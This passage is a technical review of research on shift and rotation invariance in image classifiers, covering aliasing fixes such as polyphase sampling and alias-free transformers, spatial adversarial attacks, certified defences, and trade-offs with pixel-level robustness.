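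A stronger blur doesn't solve the problem. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) point out that even an ideal blur leaves the two sampled versions slightly different, and a threshold can amplify any difference. Some nonlinear functions are safe. For example, squaring every value after an ideal blur keeps the sums of the two versions equal. Designers have since considered replacing the usual activation functions with polynomials for this reason.

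### What augmentation teaches

Training might provide the invariance that the architecture doesn't. The six networks had all been trained on random crops, so each training image was equally likely to appear at any position the crops allowed. Azulay and Weiss argue that this teaches a network to ignore shifts almost only in images that resemble the training images. A network can bring its training error to zero that way, and the loss doesn't reward any further invariance.

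Photographers tend to frame the same subject in similar ways. Almost all ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the face in the centre, so random crops cover only a narrow range of sizes and positions. Azulay and Weiss scored how typical each test image was by its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, using the features of ResNet50's next-to-last layer. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical images, but it did so in nearly 30% of cases for the least typical ones, even though these tests used the same kind of crop as training. All three networks in this comparison had similar failure rates, as one would expect if the cause lies in the dataset they share. The failure rate also varied with the size of the embedded photograph, from about 10% when it was close to the network's input size to about 30% for the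 newer networks when it was close to 100 pixels.

One could add the missing cases to the training set. Azulay and Weiss trained one network on CIFAR-10 images shrunk and placed on black, and another on images enlarged and cropped. Each became more stable mainly on the kind of image it had trained on and showed no sign of having learned shift invariance in general. Chaman and Dokmanić found a similar limit when they turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down. Shift consistency fell from 97.8% to 84.9% for a network trained with random shifts, and from 98.2% to 89.2% for a network with blurring.

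This is a poor basis for security, because an attacker can choose an unusual picture. Removing subsampling altogether does work. Azulay and Weiss trained a small network without it on CIFAR-10. The network was perfectly invariant, even for image sizes not used in training, and about as accurate (roughly 80%) as its counterpart with subsampling. But this approach requires too much computation to be practical for large images.

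### Letting the image choose the grid

Chaman and Dokmanić keep the subsampling and change the rule for which positions survive. With a stride of two there are two ways to thin out a row, keeping the even positions or keeping the odd ones. Signal processing calls the two results polyphase components. In a two-dimensional map there are four. An ordinary network always keeps the same one, and a one-pixel shift puts different content into it. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, works as follows:

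1. Split the feature maps into their four polyphase components, using the same split for all detectors.
2. Compute the size of each component, by default the square root of the sum of its squared values.
3. Keep the largest component and discard the other three.

In the example above, the dense maximum has the components [0, 1, 0, 1] and [1, 1, 1, 1], whose squared values add up to 2 and 4, so the method keeps [1, 1, 1, 1]. After a shift by one position, the two components trade places, and the method still keeps [1, 1, 1, 1]. In general, a shift only reorders the components and may shift their contents, so the method selects the same one. The two outputs are identical except for a possible shift, so a later nonlinearity can't introduce any other difference between them. Global average pooling at the end removes any remaining shift.

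The method achieves invariance by making the aliasing the same for every shift, though it doesn't prevent aliasing. A mild blur beforehand can still improve accuracy.

*Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, by Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2022), shows that size is only one possible criterion. Keeping the smallest component would be just as invariant, as would choosing by any score that depends on a component's contents and not on its place in the order or on shifts within it. They therefore let a small network learn the score. They also remark that a network that always outputs zero is perfectly shift-invariant, which shows that consistency means little without accuracy.

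With adaptive polyphase sampling, ResNet-18's consistency on CIFAR-10 rose from 90.9% to 100%, and its accuracy rose from 92.0% to 94.0%. On ImageNet, consistency rose from 80.4% to 100% and accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. The networks were perfectly consistent even before training, and they stayed so on the upside-down images, although their accuracy there was below 50%, as it was for every other network. The only exceptions were ties in two versions that also used a blur, where 2 and 10 of the 50,000 ImageNet images, respectively, had components of equal size.

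All these figures are for cyclic shifts, in which pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge, which doesn't happen with a camera. When Chaman and Dokmanić padded the CIFAR-10 images with zeros and took random crops, consistency with their method was 92.5% to 95.2%, depending on the network, compared with 88.9% to 91.4% for ordinary subsampling. Two crops of the same picture differ slightly at their borders, and each layer amplifies the difference and spreads it inwards.

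*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, March 2026) also takes its reference point from the content. The method finds the strongest response in a feature map and centres a set of smooth, wave-like curves on that peak. It measures how strongly the map matches each curve and rebuilds a smaller map from those measurements. Because the curves move with the peak, the smaller map is the same wherever the content was, though the proof covers only cyclic shifts.

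This method also reached 100% consistency on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 77.9%, against 77.1% for polyphase sampling, and on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 it was 95.5% against 94.5%. With three other networks the two methods were within 0.4 points of each other. Singh and colleagues list twelve CIFAR-10 accuracies for older methods, and all twelve match, to the second decimal, figures that Chaman and Dokmanić had already published. This suggests the networks were not trained side by side, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that the new method is more accurate. The new layer takes 2.71 milliseconds in their timing test, about as long as polyphase sampling (2.56) and ten times as long as max pooling (0.27).

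Centring everything on one peak also looks risky against an attacker, because anyone who can produce the strongest response in the image controls where the curves go. Singh and colleagues erased patches from their test images but did not test an attacker who inserts one.

### A transformer that resists the worst shift

Transformers also have a sampling problem. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, so a shift of one pixel changes the contents of every patch. It then turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. This is in effect a convolution with a stride equal to the patch width. The network usually adds a code for each token's position, then mixes the tokens by attention, which weights them by how well they match.

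Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, redesigned each step that breaks equivariance, starting from an existing transformer called XCiT. Four changes do most of the work:

- A short convolutional network with several small strides produces the tokens, and a filter removes fine detail before each subsampling. One large stride would need a blur so heavy that little detail would survive.
- Each activation function runs on a temporarily enlarged map. A nonlinearity creates detail too fine for the original grid, and the larger grid can hold much of it until a filter removes it and the map returns to its old size.
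- The position codes are gone.
- The step that rescales the tokens divides by one number for the whole layer, where the usual version divides each token by its own.

Attention itself needed no repair, because XCiT uses an unusual form of it. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other. XCiT compares channels, where a channel is one entry of the token lists followed across all positions, much like a feature map. Let $Q$, $K$ and $V$ be three matrices that the layer computes from the tokens, with one row per position and one column per channel. Michaeli and Soudry study layers of the form

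$$Q\,f(K^{\top}V),$$

where $f$ can be any function. Each entry of $K^{\top}V$ multiplies two channels position by position and adds up the products. When the image shifts, both channels shift together and the sum stays the same, just as in global pooling. For shifts by a fraction of a pixel the same result follows from Fourier analysis, in which a shift multiplies both channels by matching phase factors that cancel. So $f(K^{\top}V)$ is invariant, $Q$ moves with the image, and their product moves with the image too. XCiT's attention has the three matrices in different roles, but the argument carries over.

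The most important test here measures worst-case accuracy against an attacker who can try every cyclic shift on a grid. The whole-pixel grid reaches 6 pixels in each direction and the half-pixel grid reaches 3, so each has 169 positions. Because the attacker tries them all, the figures are exact worst-case accuracies for these grids, not just upper bounds.

| ImageNet accuracy (%) | No attack | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst half-pixel shift |
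|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4 | 50.9 | 52.9 |
| with polyphase sampling | 68.4 | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| alias-free | 70.5 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| with polyphase sampling | 81.3 | 81.3 | 78.2 |
| alias-free | 81.8 | 81.3 | 81.1 |

The attacker lowers the accuracy of XCiT-Nano, the ordinary small-budget model, by nearly 20 points without altering the picture's content. The model looks much more robust under a random shift, which leaves 83.7% of its predictions unchanged. Polyphase sampling loses no accuracy under whole-pixel shifts, as its design guarantees, but a half-pixel shift creates new pixel values between the old ones, and no reordering of components can account for those. The half-pixel test still understates how vulnerable polyphase sampling is. Any two half-pixel shifts in the same direction differ by a whole number of pixels, so the attacker has only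 four essentially different images to choose from. Michaeli and Soudry expect larger losses for shifts by arbitrary fractions of a pixel.

The alias-free models lose at most one point in either test. They are not perfectly invariant, because their activation function creates some detail that even the enlarged map can't hold. Polynomial activations would avoid this problem, and with them consistency reached 99.7%, but the Nano model's accuracy fell from 70.4% to 65.8%. The models are also protected only against shifts, not against rotations or small changes to pixel values. Some researchers think shift invariance even makes a model more vulnerable to small pixel changes.

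### Shifts that a camera could produce

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested shifts that imitate a slight turn of the camera, where a strip of the scene leaves the picture on one side and a new strip enters on the other. A one-pixel shift significantly changed the image representation for about 40% of test images in leading models of the time, including a version of open-CLIP trained on the two-billion-image LAION collection. Models built to withstand cyclic shifts did better, but realistic one-pixel shifts could still fool them 11% of the time. Perfect scores on cyclic shifts therefore overstate how robust a classifier would be in deployment.

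The alias-free transformer also held up against two kinds of shift that its proof doesn't cover. Michaeli and Soudry let the attacker choose among crops displaced by up to 6 pixels, and separately among shifts in steps of a sixth of a pixel, made by the ordinary interpolation that image software uses. In both tests their model kept the highest accuracy across the range of shifts, ahead of plain XCiT, the polyphase version and three other transformers. They plot these results but don't tabulate them. The standard vision transformer did worst on the displaced crops but surprisingly well on the fractional shifts, where it beat XCiT and two other models designed to be more like convolutional networks.

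The main drawback is computing time. Training the alias-free XCiT-Small took 487 hours on eight graphics processors, against 98 hours with polyphase sampling and 69 for the original. Most of the extra time goes into repeatedly enlarging and shrinking feature maps, which current hardware doesn't do efficiently. Accuracy on ImageNet barely fell, but on three smaller datasets the alias-free models lost between 0.7 and 1.9 points when trained from scratch.

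A simpler approach is to standardise the input and leave the network unchanged. According to Michaeli and Soudry, Shifman and Weiss's method does this by converting each image to a canonical version before classification. With this method, a one-pixel shift could fool state-of-the-art models less than 5% of the time, while accuracy fell by about 1%.

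## Searching for the rotation and shift that fools a classifier

The repairs to subsampling, even in the alias-free transformer, protect a network against shifts but not rotations. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let the attacker both rotate and shift the image in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, and a modest rotation combined with a small shift fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on nearly every image.

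### Three ways to search

The attack rotates the image by an angle $\theta$ around its centre and then shifts it by $(\delta u,\delta v)$. A pixel at $(u,v)$, measured from the centre, moves to a new position $(u',v')$ with

$$u'=u\cos\theta-v\sin\theta+\delta u,\qquad v'=u\sin\theta+v\cos\theta+\delta v.$$

Rotating and shifting an image puts most of the new positions between pixels, so the program interpolates and fills the empty corners with black. The attacker may rotate the image by up to 30 degrees either way and shift it by up to roughly 10% of its width in each direction. That is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits in images 28 pixels wide) and 24 for ImageNet.

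Engstrom and colleagues compared three searches for the most damaging combination:

- The gradient search starts from a random angle and shift and takes 200 steps in the direction that raises the loss. This is PGD applied to three numbers instead of thousands of pixels, and it needs white-box access.
- The grid search tries 31 angles and 5 shifts in each direction, 775 combinations in all, and counts the image as lost if any of them causes an error.
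- The "worst of 10" search draws ten combinations at random and keeps the one on which the network does worst. Like the grid, it needs only the network's outputs.

The table gives the accuracy of networks with ordinary training.

| Accuracy (%) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient search | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
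| Worst of 10 | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid, shifts only | 89.8 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Grid, rotations only | 71.0 | 24.7 | 45.0 |
| Grid, both | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

The MNIST network ends in global average pooling and keeps most of its accuracy when the attacker can only shift the digit. Accuracy falls much further when the attacker can rotate it, and combining the two changes is far worse than either alone. This is expected if pooling over positions helps with shifts but doesn't help a detector for upright strokes recognize tilted ones.

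The results are less clear on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues wanted to rule out that the attack works by pushing parts of the object out of the frame, so they put the photographs on a larger black canvas and trained new networks on them. Accuracy under the full grid was even lower, at 15.4%, and shifts alone reduced it from 73.6% to 28.0%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with the larger canvas was 83.4% under shifts alone, so rotation was still the main problem there.

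The grid is also fairly coarse. On ImageNet, the search tries five evenly spaced shifts between −24 and 24 pixels. These are 12 pixels apart, so it never compares neighbouring pixel positions, where Azulay and Weiss found that classifiers fail. The true worst-case accuracy is probably lower than the figure in the table.

### Why following the gradient fails

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 200 gradient steps to find a rotation and shift lowered accuracy about as much as picking one at random. Gradient attacks work very well at finding small pixel changes that fool a classifier, as Mądry and colleagues showed with restarts of projected gradient descent (PGD).

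Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss as a function of angle and shift for a few images and found many local peaks, most of them low. Suppose the loss at rotations of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 degrees is 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 2.5, and that the network makes an error when the loss exceeds 1. A search that starts at 0 and climbs stops at 2 degrees, but a grid search tries all five angles and finds the error at 8. An attacker who can adjust thousands of pixels can usually escape a low peak by finding another direction that increases the loss, but there are few directions to try when only the angle and two shifts can change. On MNIST the surface has fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient doesn't indicate which way to move.

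The angles that fool a classifier are also scattered, so it may get an image right at one angle, wrong at a slightly larger one and right again beyond that.

A weak gradient attack can therefore make a network look invariant when it isn't. The clearest case is the ImageNet network that Engstrom and colleagues trained on randomly rotated and shifted images. Its accuracy was 66.0% on untouched images, 66.1% under the gradient attack and 32.9% under the grid search. An evaluator who ran only the gradient attack would conclude that rotations and shifts do no harm.

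This casts some doubt on earlier measurements. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) used a gradient-based search called ManiFool to find small transformations that fool networks and to compare networks. Engstrom and colleagues point out that nobody knows how close its results come to those of an exhaustive search. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) avoids the problem by searching the whole range of rotations, shifts and changes of size, and applies this method to large ImageNet models.

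### Training on the worst of ten

For adversarial training against rotations and shifts, the gradient attack is too weak and the full grid search is too slow, so Engstrom and colleagues used the worst of 10. For every training image, they drew ten random transformations, ran the network on each, and trained it on the one with the highest loss. This made training about six times slower.

They also tried a defence that doesn't change training. At test time, the program makes several copies of the image, rotates and shifts each at random by up to 15 degrees and 5% of the image's width, and returns the class that the network predicts most often. The next table shows accuracy under the full grid.

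| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
| Adversarial, on pixel changes | 1.2 | 6.0 | not tested |
| Random rotations and shifts | 95.8 | 58.9 | 32.9 |
| Worst of 10 | 97.3 | 69.2 | 52.8 |
| Worst of 10, with a vote | 98.5 | 81.5 | 56.5 |

(In the last row, the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained on a slightly wider range of transformations than the attacker could use.)

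Adversarial training on pixel changes, the standard defence, is nearly useless against this attacker. Training on random transformations is enough for MNIST digits, but on ImageNet it raises accuracy under attack by less than two points and lowers ordinary accuracy by ten. Training on the worst of 10 random transformations raises ImageNet accuracy under attack by 21 points without reducing ordinary accuracy. The vote is less reliable without this worst-of-10 training, raising the ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy to 40.2% but lowering the MNIST network's to 18.8%.

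Some of this robustness depends on how the program fills the corners that rotation leaves empty. A CIFAR-10 network trained on random transformations with black corners kept 59.9% accuracy when the attacker also used black, but only 40.6% when the attacker filled the corners with a mirror image of the picture. Training on both kinds of filling recovered most of the difference. Turning a real camera would bring new scenery into the corners, which Engstrom and colleagues did not test.

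A classifier's architecture can also make it harder to fool. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested networks whose equivariance to rotation lets them pool over orientation as well as position. These networks were significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks than regular ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The method in *Training or Architecture?* (2021) instead rotates every input to a standard orientation before classifying it. This gives an exact guarantee for three-dimensional point clouds, but interpolation prevents one for ordinary images.

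### Are the two kinds of robustness independent or opposed?

Engstrom and colleagues call robustness to pixel changes and robustness to rotations and shifts "largely orthogonal", meaning that you can infer little about one from the other. They also found that combining both kinds of change in an attack lowers accuracy by roughly the sum of the losses each causes alone.

The MNIST results suggest that training on pixel attacks can make a network less robust to shifts. Under shifts alone, the network trained on pixel attacks kept 34.1% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary one. Global average pooling evidently doesn't guarantee tolerance of shifts, which also depends on what the rest of the network has learned.

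Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that the two must conflict in a toy model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and an image consists of one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0\sim\mathcal N(y,\;\alpha^{-2}),\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\;1),\qquad \eta=\alpha/\sqrt d .$$

With $\alpha=2$ and $d=10{,}000$, $\eta$ is $0.02$. The strong feature has the same sign as the label about 98% of the time. Each weak feature is almost pure noise, but their sum has a mean of $200y$ and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign also matches the label about 98% of the time.

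A pixel attacker allowed to change every value by $2\eta=0.04$ can move the mean of the sum from $200y$ to $-200y$, which makes a classifier based on the weak features wrong about 98% of the time. The same attack hardly affects the strong feature.

The spatial attacker has the opposite effect. The features lie on a two-dimensional grid, and a shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction can put the strong feature at any of 7 × 7 = 49 positions. Moving the weak features makes no difference because they are interchangeable. A classifier that relies on the strong feature no longer has a fixed position at which to find it. It can instead ignore all 49 positions and use the remaining weak features, but then the pixel attacker defeats it.

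Pooling doesn't help much here. The sum over all 49 positions stays the same wherever the strong feature moves, but the noise from the other 48 has a standard deviation of about 7, compared with a signal of about 2, so the sign of the sum is right only about 61% of the time. The pixel attack reduces that to chance.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that for any classifier, the average of the two error rates is at least $1/2-O(1/\sqrt N)$, where $N$ is the number of positions, so for large $N$ no classifier does much better than guessing. They acknowledge that the model is much simpler than real data. Its key assumption is artificial because in a photograph, the features around an object move with it and can help to locate it.

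The conflict was much milder in their experiments. They trained networks on whichever of the two attacks was worse for each image. On CIFAR-10, with a pixel limit of 4/255, the network kept 65.7% accuracy against an attacker who could choose either attack, while a specialist trained only on pixel changes kept 71.0% against that attack alone. On MNIST, the jointly trained network kept 83.8%, and the two specialists kept 91.4% and 94.6% against their own attacks. Accuracy fell further, to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and 62.6% on MNIST, when the attacker split the budget between a smaller rotation and a smaller pixel change. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) also found that its best joint method fell short of specialised models in all but one setting.

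Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, looked for the trade-off with random rotations of up to 180 degrees instead of the worst ones. As they widened the range of rotations in training, networks became more invariant to rotation and less robust to pixel attacks, and this also happened with rotation-equivariant networks. Wider pixel limits in adversarial training had the reverse effect. Their CIFAR-10 results for a VGG16 network show what it costs to pursue both (the pixel attack is PGD at 8/255):

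| Training | No attack (%) | Pixel attack (%) | Random rotation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 0.1 | 34.0 |
| Random rotations | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
| Adversarial | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
| Adversarial, on randomly rotated images | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
| The same, with gradually harder attacks | 66.6 | 37.2 | 63.0 |

Adversarial training alone barely changed the accuracy on rotated images (33.1% against 34.0%), which fits the view that the two kinds of robustness are independent. The trade-off appears when one network has to learn both. Training for one and then the other didn't work, because the network lost the first while learning the second. The last row shows results for the remedy that Kamath and colleagues propose, which starts from a network trained on random rotations and raises the range of angles and the pixel limit in steps. This recovers part of the loss, which suggests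 that some of the apparent trade-off comes from the difficulty of training.

They also prove a trade-off in a toy model, but it is weaker than Tramèr and Boneh's. The strong feature in this model stays at the centre of the image and agrees with the label with probability $p$. A classifier that uses only this feature has accuracy $p$ under both kinds of change, so the theorem only rules out accuracy above $p$ on both.

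The experiments suggest a moderate trade-off, weaker than the near-total conflict in the first toy model. Small movements can also help against pixel attacks. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) combines a network's internal responses to slightly shifted or rotated copies of the input, which made a ResNet-50 more robust to pixel changes at every attack strength tested.

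### Rotation tests on vision-language models

More recent tests use vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, rotated images 30 degrees left and right. At least one of the two rotations changed the answer for 15% of images with GPT-4o and 16% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Cyclic shifts of up to 16 pixels changed it for 19% and 17%, respectively. The shifts are the cleaner test because rotating an image can change the right answer to some questions, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up.

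Newer models detect rotation well in photographs and less well in sparse drawings. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, showed models pairs of images and asked whether rotating the first could give the second. When the correct answer was yes, GPT-5.2 gave it for 99% of photographs, 85% of sketches and 70% of handwritten characters from 50 scripts. The figures for Gemini-2.5-Pro were 85%, 73% and 55%. This task differs from classifying a rotated object, so a low score doesn't show that the model would mislabel the object. Neither team searched for the worst angle for each image, so an attacker could probably cause more errors than Rosenfeld and colleagues measured.

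### Proving that no rotation works

A grid search can miss an angle between two grid points. Certified defences close that gap, and they do so in two main ways.

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) has the classifier take a majority vote over copies of the image with random noise added, which makes it possible to prove that its answer survives any pixel change up to a certain size. The method rotates the image to many closely spaced angles and calculates how much the pixels could differ at any angle in between. If the largest such difference is smaller than the proven size, no rotation in the range can change the answer. The vote relies on sampling, so the proof has a 0.1% chance of error. The guarantee about rotation depends on robustness to pixel changes, which suggests that the two kinds of robustness are not simply opposed.

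For rotations of up to 30 degrees, certified accuracy was 63.6% on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network's accuracy under attack was only 21.4%. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 30.4%, but the certified network's accuracy on unaltered images was only 46.2%, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. Under the strongest attacks tested, the two had similar accuracy (37.8% and 37.0%, respectively). Certifying one ImageNet image took between 200 and 2,000 seconds.

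The second approach gives deterministic proofs. As the angle changes, each pixel's value traces a curve, and the method encloses that curve between two straight lines:

$$\underline A\,\theta+\underline B\;\le\; g(\theta)\;\le\;\overline A\,\theta+\overline B .$$

To find the lower line, the program fits a line beneath the pixel's value at sampled angles. This line could still cross the curve between samples, so the program calculates how fast the gap between the line and the curve can change. If the gap is 0.03 at the middle of an interval and can change by at most 0.02 per degree, it is at least 0.01 anywhere within one degree of the middle. Where the smallest possible gap is negative, the program lowers the line by that amount. A verifier then carries the bounds through the network and checks that the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every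 other class.

Such proofs used to be too slow for training. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, built a verifier between 60 and 42,600 times faster than its predecessors and were the first to train networks for deterministic guarantees against these transformations. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, sped up DeepG, an older and more precise method, by up to 526 times with equivalent precision. They did this by replacing its slow steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate in parallel. They certified networks on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, without any special training for rotation, and they want to use the method on systems that detect runways during landing. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends this kind of proof from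 two-dimensional transformations to changes of perspective, such as when a camera views a flat surface from a different angle.

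## Small pixel changes against networks that pool

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that pooling can make classifiers more vulnerable to norm-bounded attacks, even though it was designed to tolerate movement and these attacks leave everything in place. They reason that a classifier that has to ignore position may have only weak evidence left for telling classes apart.

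### A white dot and a black dot

Their main example has two classes with one image each, a white dot on a grey background and a black dot on the same background. Grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1, and $d$ is the number of pixels.

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the products. With the weights scaled so that $\|w\|_2=1$, its margin is the gap between the scores of the two classes. If the dot is always in the same place, the best classifier puts all its weight on that pixel. The scores are then 1 and −1, so the margin is 2. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to shift the score by half the margin, which takes a change of length 1 and erases the dot.

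Now suppose the classifier must also be right about every cyclic shift of the two images. Write $x^s$ for the image shifted by $s$. Over all $d$ shifts, each pixel value meets each weight exactly once, so the average score is

$$\frac1d\sum_{s}w\cdot x^{s}=\frac1d\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j x_j\Big).$$

The lowest score among the white-dot images can't be above their average, and the highest score among the black-dot images can't be below theirs. The margin is therefore at most the difference between the two averages. That difference is largest when all the weights are equal, which makes their sum $\sqrt d$. So the best shift-invariant linear classifier gives every pixel the same weight, which means that it can use only the average brightness. The pixels of the two images sum to 1 and −1, and the margin is

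$$\frac{1}{d}\cdot\sqrt d\cdot\big(1-(-1)\big)=\frac{2}{\sqrt d}.$$

For an image of 28×28 pixels, $\sqrt d$ is 28, and the smallest change that fools the classifier drops from 1 to 1/28, or about 0.036. The attacker darkens every pixel by 1/784, about a sixth of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, which leaves the dot plainly white.

Singla and colleagues prove that some neural networks, although not linear, behave this way on the two dots. Their proof covers infinitely wide networks with two layers and no bias terms (constants added to each response), which mathematicians can analyse exactly. With a convolutional layer and global average pooling, such a network again decides by average brightness. A fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own weights, keeps the margin of 2. Real networks of ordinary width gave similar results, with an average distance to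 a fooling image close to 1 for the fully connected network and about $1/\sqrt d$ for the convolutional one.

Shift invariance doesn't make this result inevitable for a nonlinear classifier, however. A rule that adds the largest pixel value in the image to the smallest gives 1 for a white dot and −1 for a black dot, wherever the dot is. The smallest attack that brings the 1 down to 0 darkens the dot and one background pixel by 0.5 each, a change of length 0.71 whatever the size of the image. This rule is equivalent to global max pooling over a bright-dot detector and a dark-dot detector. A robust invariant solution therefore exists, but the trained networks didn't learn it.

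### Digits with more and less padding

The cleanest experiment on real data uses MNIST digits and a network with a single convolutional layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the whole image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. Singla and colleagues then padded the image by wrapping it around at the edges, keeping the filters the same size. This gives each filter more positions, and the network averages over them.

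Shift consistency was 18% without padding and stayed between 15% and 22% with up to 12 pixels of padding. It then rose to 38% at 20 pixels, 71% at 24 and 98% at 28. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to pixel attacks. This is consistent with comparisons on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), where fully connected networks and small convolutional ones had similar accuracy on untouched images, but the fully connected networks were more robust, especially against larger changes.

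One likely reason is that MNIST digits are centred. A network that is sensitive to position can use the location of each stroke as evidence, much as the fully connected network does with the dot. An invariant network can't, and its invariance brings no benefit here because the test digits are centred too. The comparison could differ on data where the position of objects varies.

The attack was also fairly light, with 10 PGD steps from one random starting point, each step a fifth of the size limit. If it failed more often on fully connected networks than on convolutional ones, part of the gap between them would come from the attack. More steps and restarts would have shown whether this was so, and would have taken little compute on networks this small.

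### AlexNet, ResNets and transformers

Singla and colleagues compared existing photograph classifiers that differ in shift consistency. AlexNet, an early convolutional network that ends in dense layers instead of global pooling, has a consistency of 78% on ImageNet, while the other convolutional networks they compared are all above 85%. AlexNet was also the outlier under PGD attacks, losing accuracy more slowly than the rest. Its lack of batch normalisation, a step that rescales responses during training, does not seem to explain this, because VGG networks without that step were also much less robust than AlexNet.

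Two vision transformers were much more robust than two ResNets with the same pretraining data, although the transformers had lower consistencies (78% and 84%, against 87% and 88%). On CIFAR-10, AlexNet and a sparse fully connected network started with lower accuracy (35% and 29%) than five ResNet variants (all above 75%), but their accuracy fell more slowly as the attack grew stronger.

These results fit the hypothesis but are weak evidence for it. AlexNet differs from a ResNet in depth, in how its layers connect and in accuracy, and a transformer differs from a ResNet in nearly every part of its design. Any of these differences could affect robustness, and there are too few networks here to separate their effects. Singla and colleagues only conjecture that the lack of built-in invariance explains the transformers' advantage. A better test would switch only the invariance on and off within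 one architecture. Adaptive polyphase sampling would suit this test because it adds no weights.

### Sine waves reverse the result

Singla and colleagues also built two artificial data sets to find out why invariance should matter, and one of them produced the opposite result. Each example is a list of 2,000 numbers. The first data set contains random patterns at right angles to each other. The second contains sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. The table shows the average length of the smallest change the attack found.

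| Data | Examples per class | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patterns | 50 | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Random patterns | 200 | 0.060 | 0.024 |
| Waves | 50 | 0.129 | 0.272 |
| Waves | 200 | 0.103 | 0.326 |

The invariant network is about three times as easy to fool with random patterns, but two to three times as hard to fool with waves.

The effect of shift invariance depends on what a shift does to the data. A shifted random pattern looks unlike the original, so a network that must treat all the shifts alike has far more patterns to separate. A shifted sine wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine at the same frequency, and both are already in the class. Invariance then does no harm and may even help, since the network can respond to the frequency and ignore where the wave starts.

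The waves also show that we can infer little about real networks from the theorem about linear classifiers. Every wave averages to zero, so a shift-invariant linear classifier, which can use only average brightness, could not tell the two classes apart. The convolutional network separated them easily.

Singla and colleagues also tested whether the number of dimensions or the margin makes networks easier to fool. Using only fully connected networks, they gave all examples in a class a shared component and varied its strength. With no shared component, the fooling distance was 0.106 for 50 examples per class and 0.060 for 200. With a strong one, which guarantees a wide margin, the distances were 0.181 and 0.170, so the number of examples made little difference. They tentatively conclude that shift invariance reduces robustness when it shrinks the margin. How often this happens with photographs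 is still an open question, though the trade-off that Kamath and colleagues found between rotation invariance and pixel robustness is consistent with their conclusion.

### When a classifier ignores too much

A classifier can also fail by keeping its answer when the correct answer has changed. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits until people read them as different digits, then compared the models' answers with the people's.

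For each digit, the researchers' program found the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and changed the digit towards it without changing any pixel by more than a set limit. One researcher also edited digits by hand under the same limit. Forty people labelled the results. With a limit of 0.4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, at least 70% agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the hand-made ones. This isn't surprising, because an attacker can raise the background to 0.4 and lower the strokes to 0.6. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same plain grey.

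One of the models was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. It gave the original label for 96% of the automatic examples but agreed with the people on only 63% of those examples and 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof is valid, but it relies on the false assumption that the original label is correct for every image within the limit.

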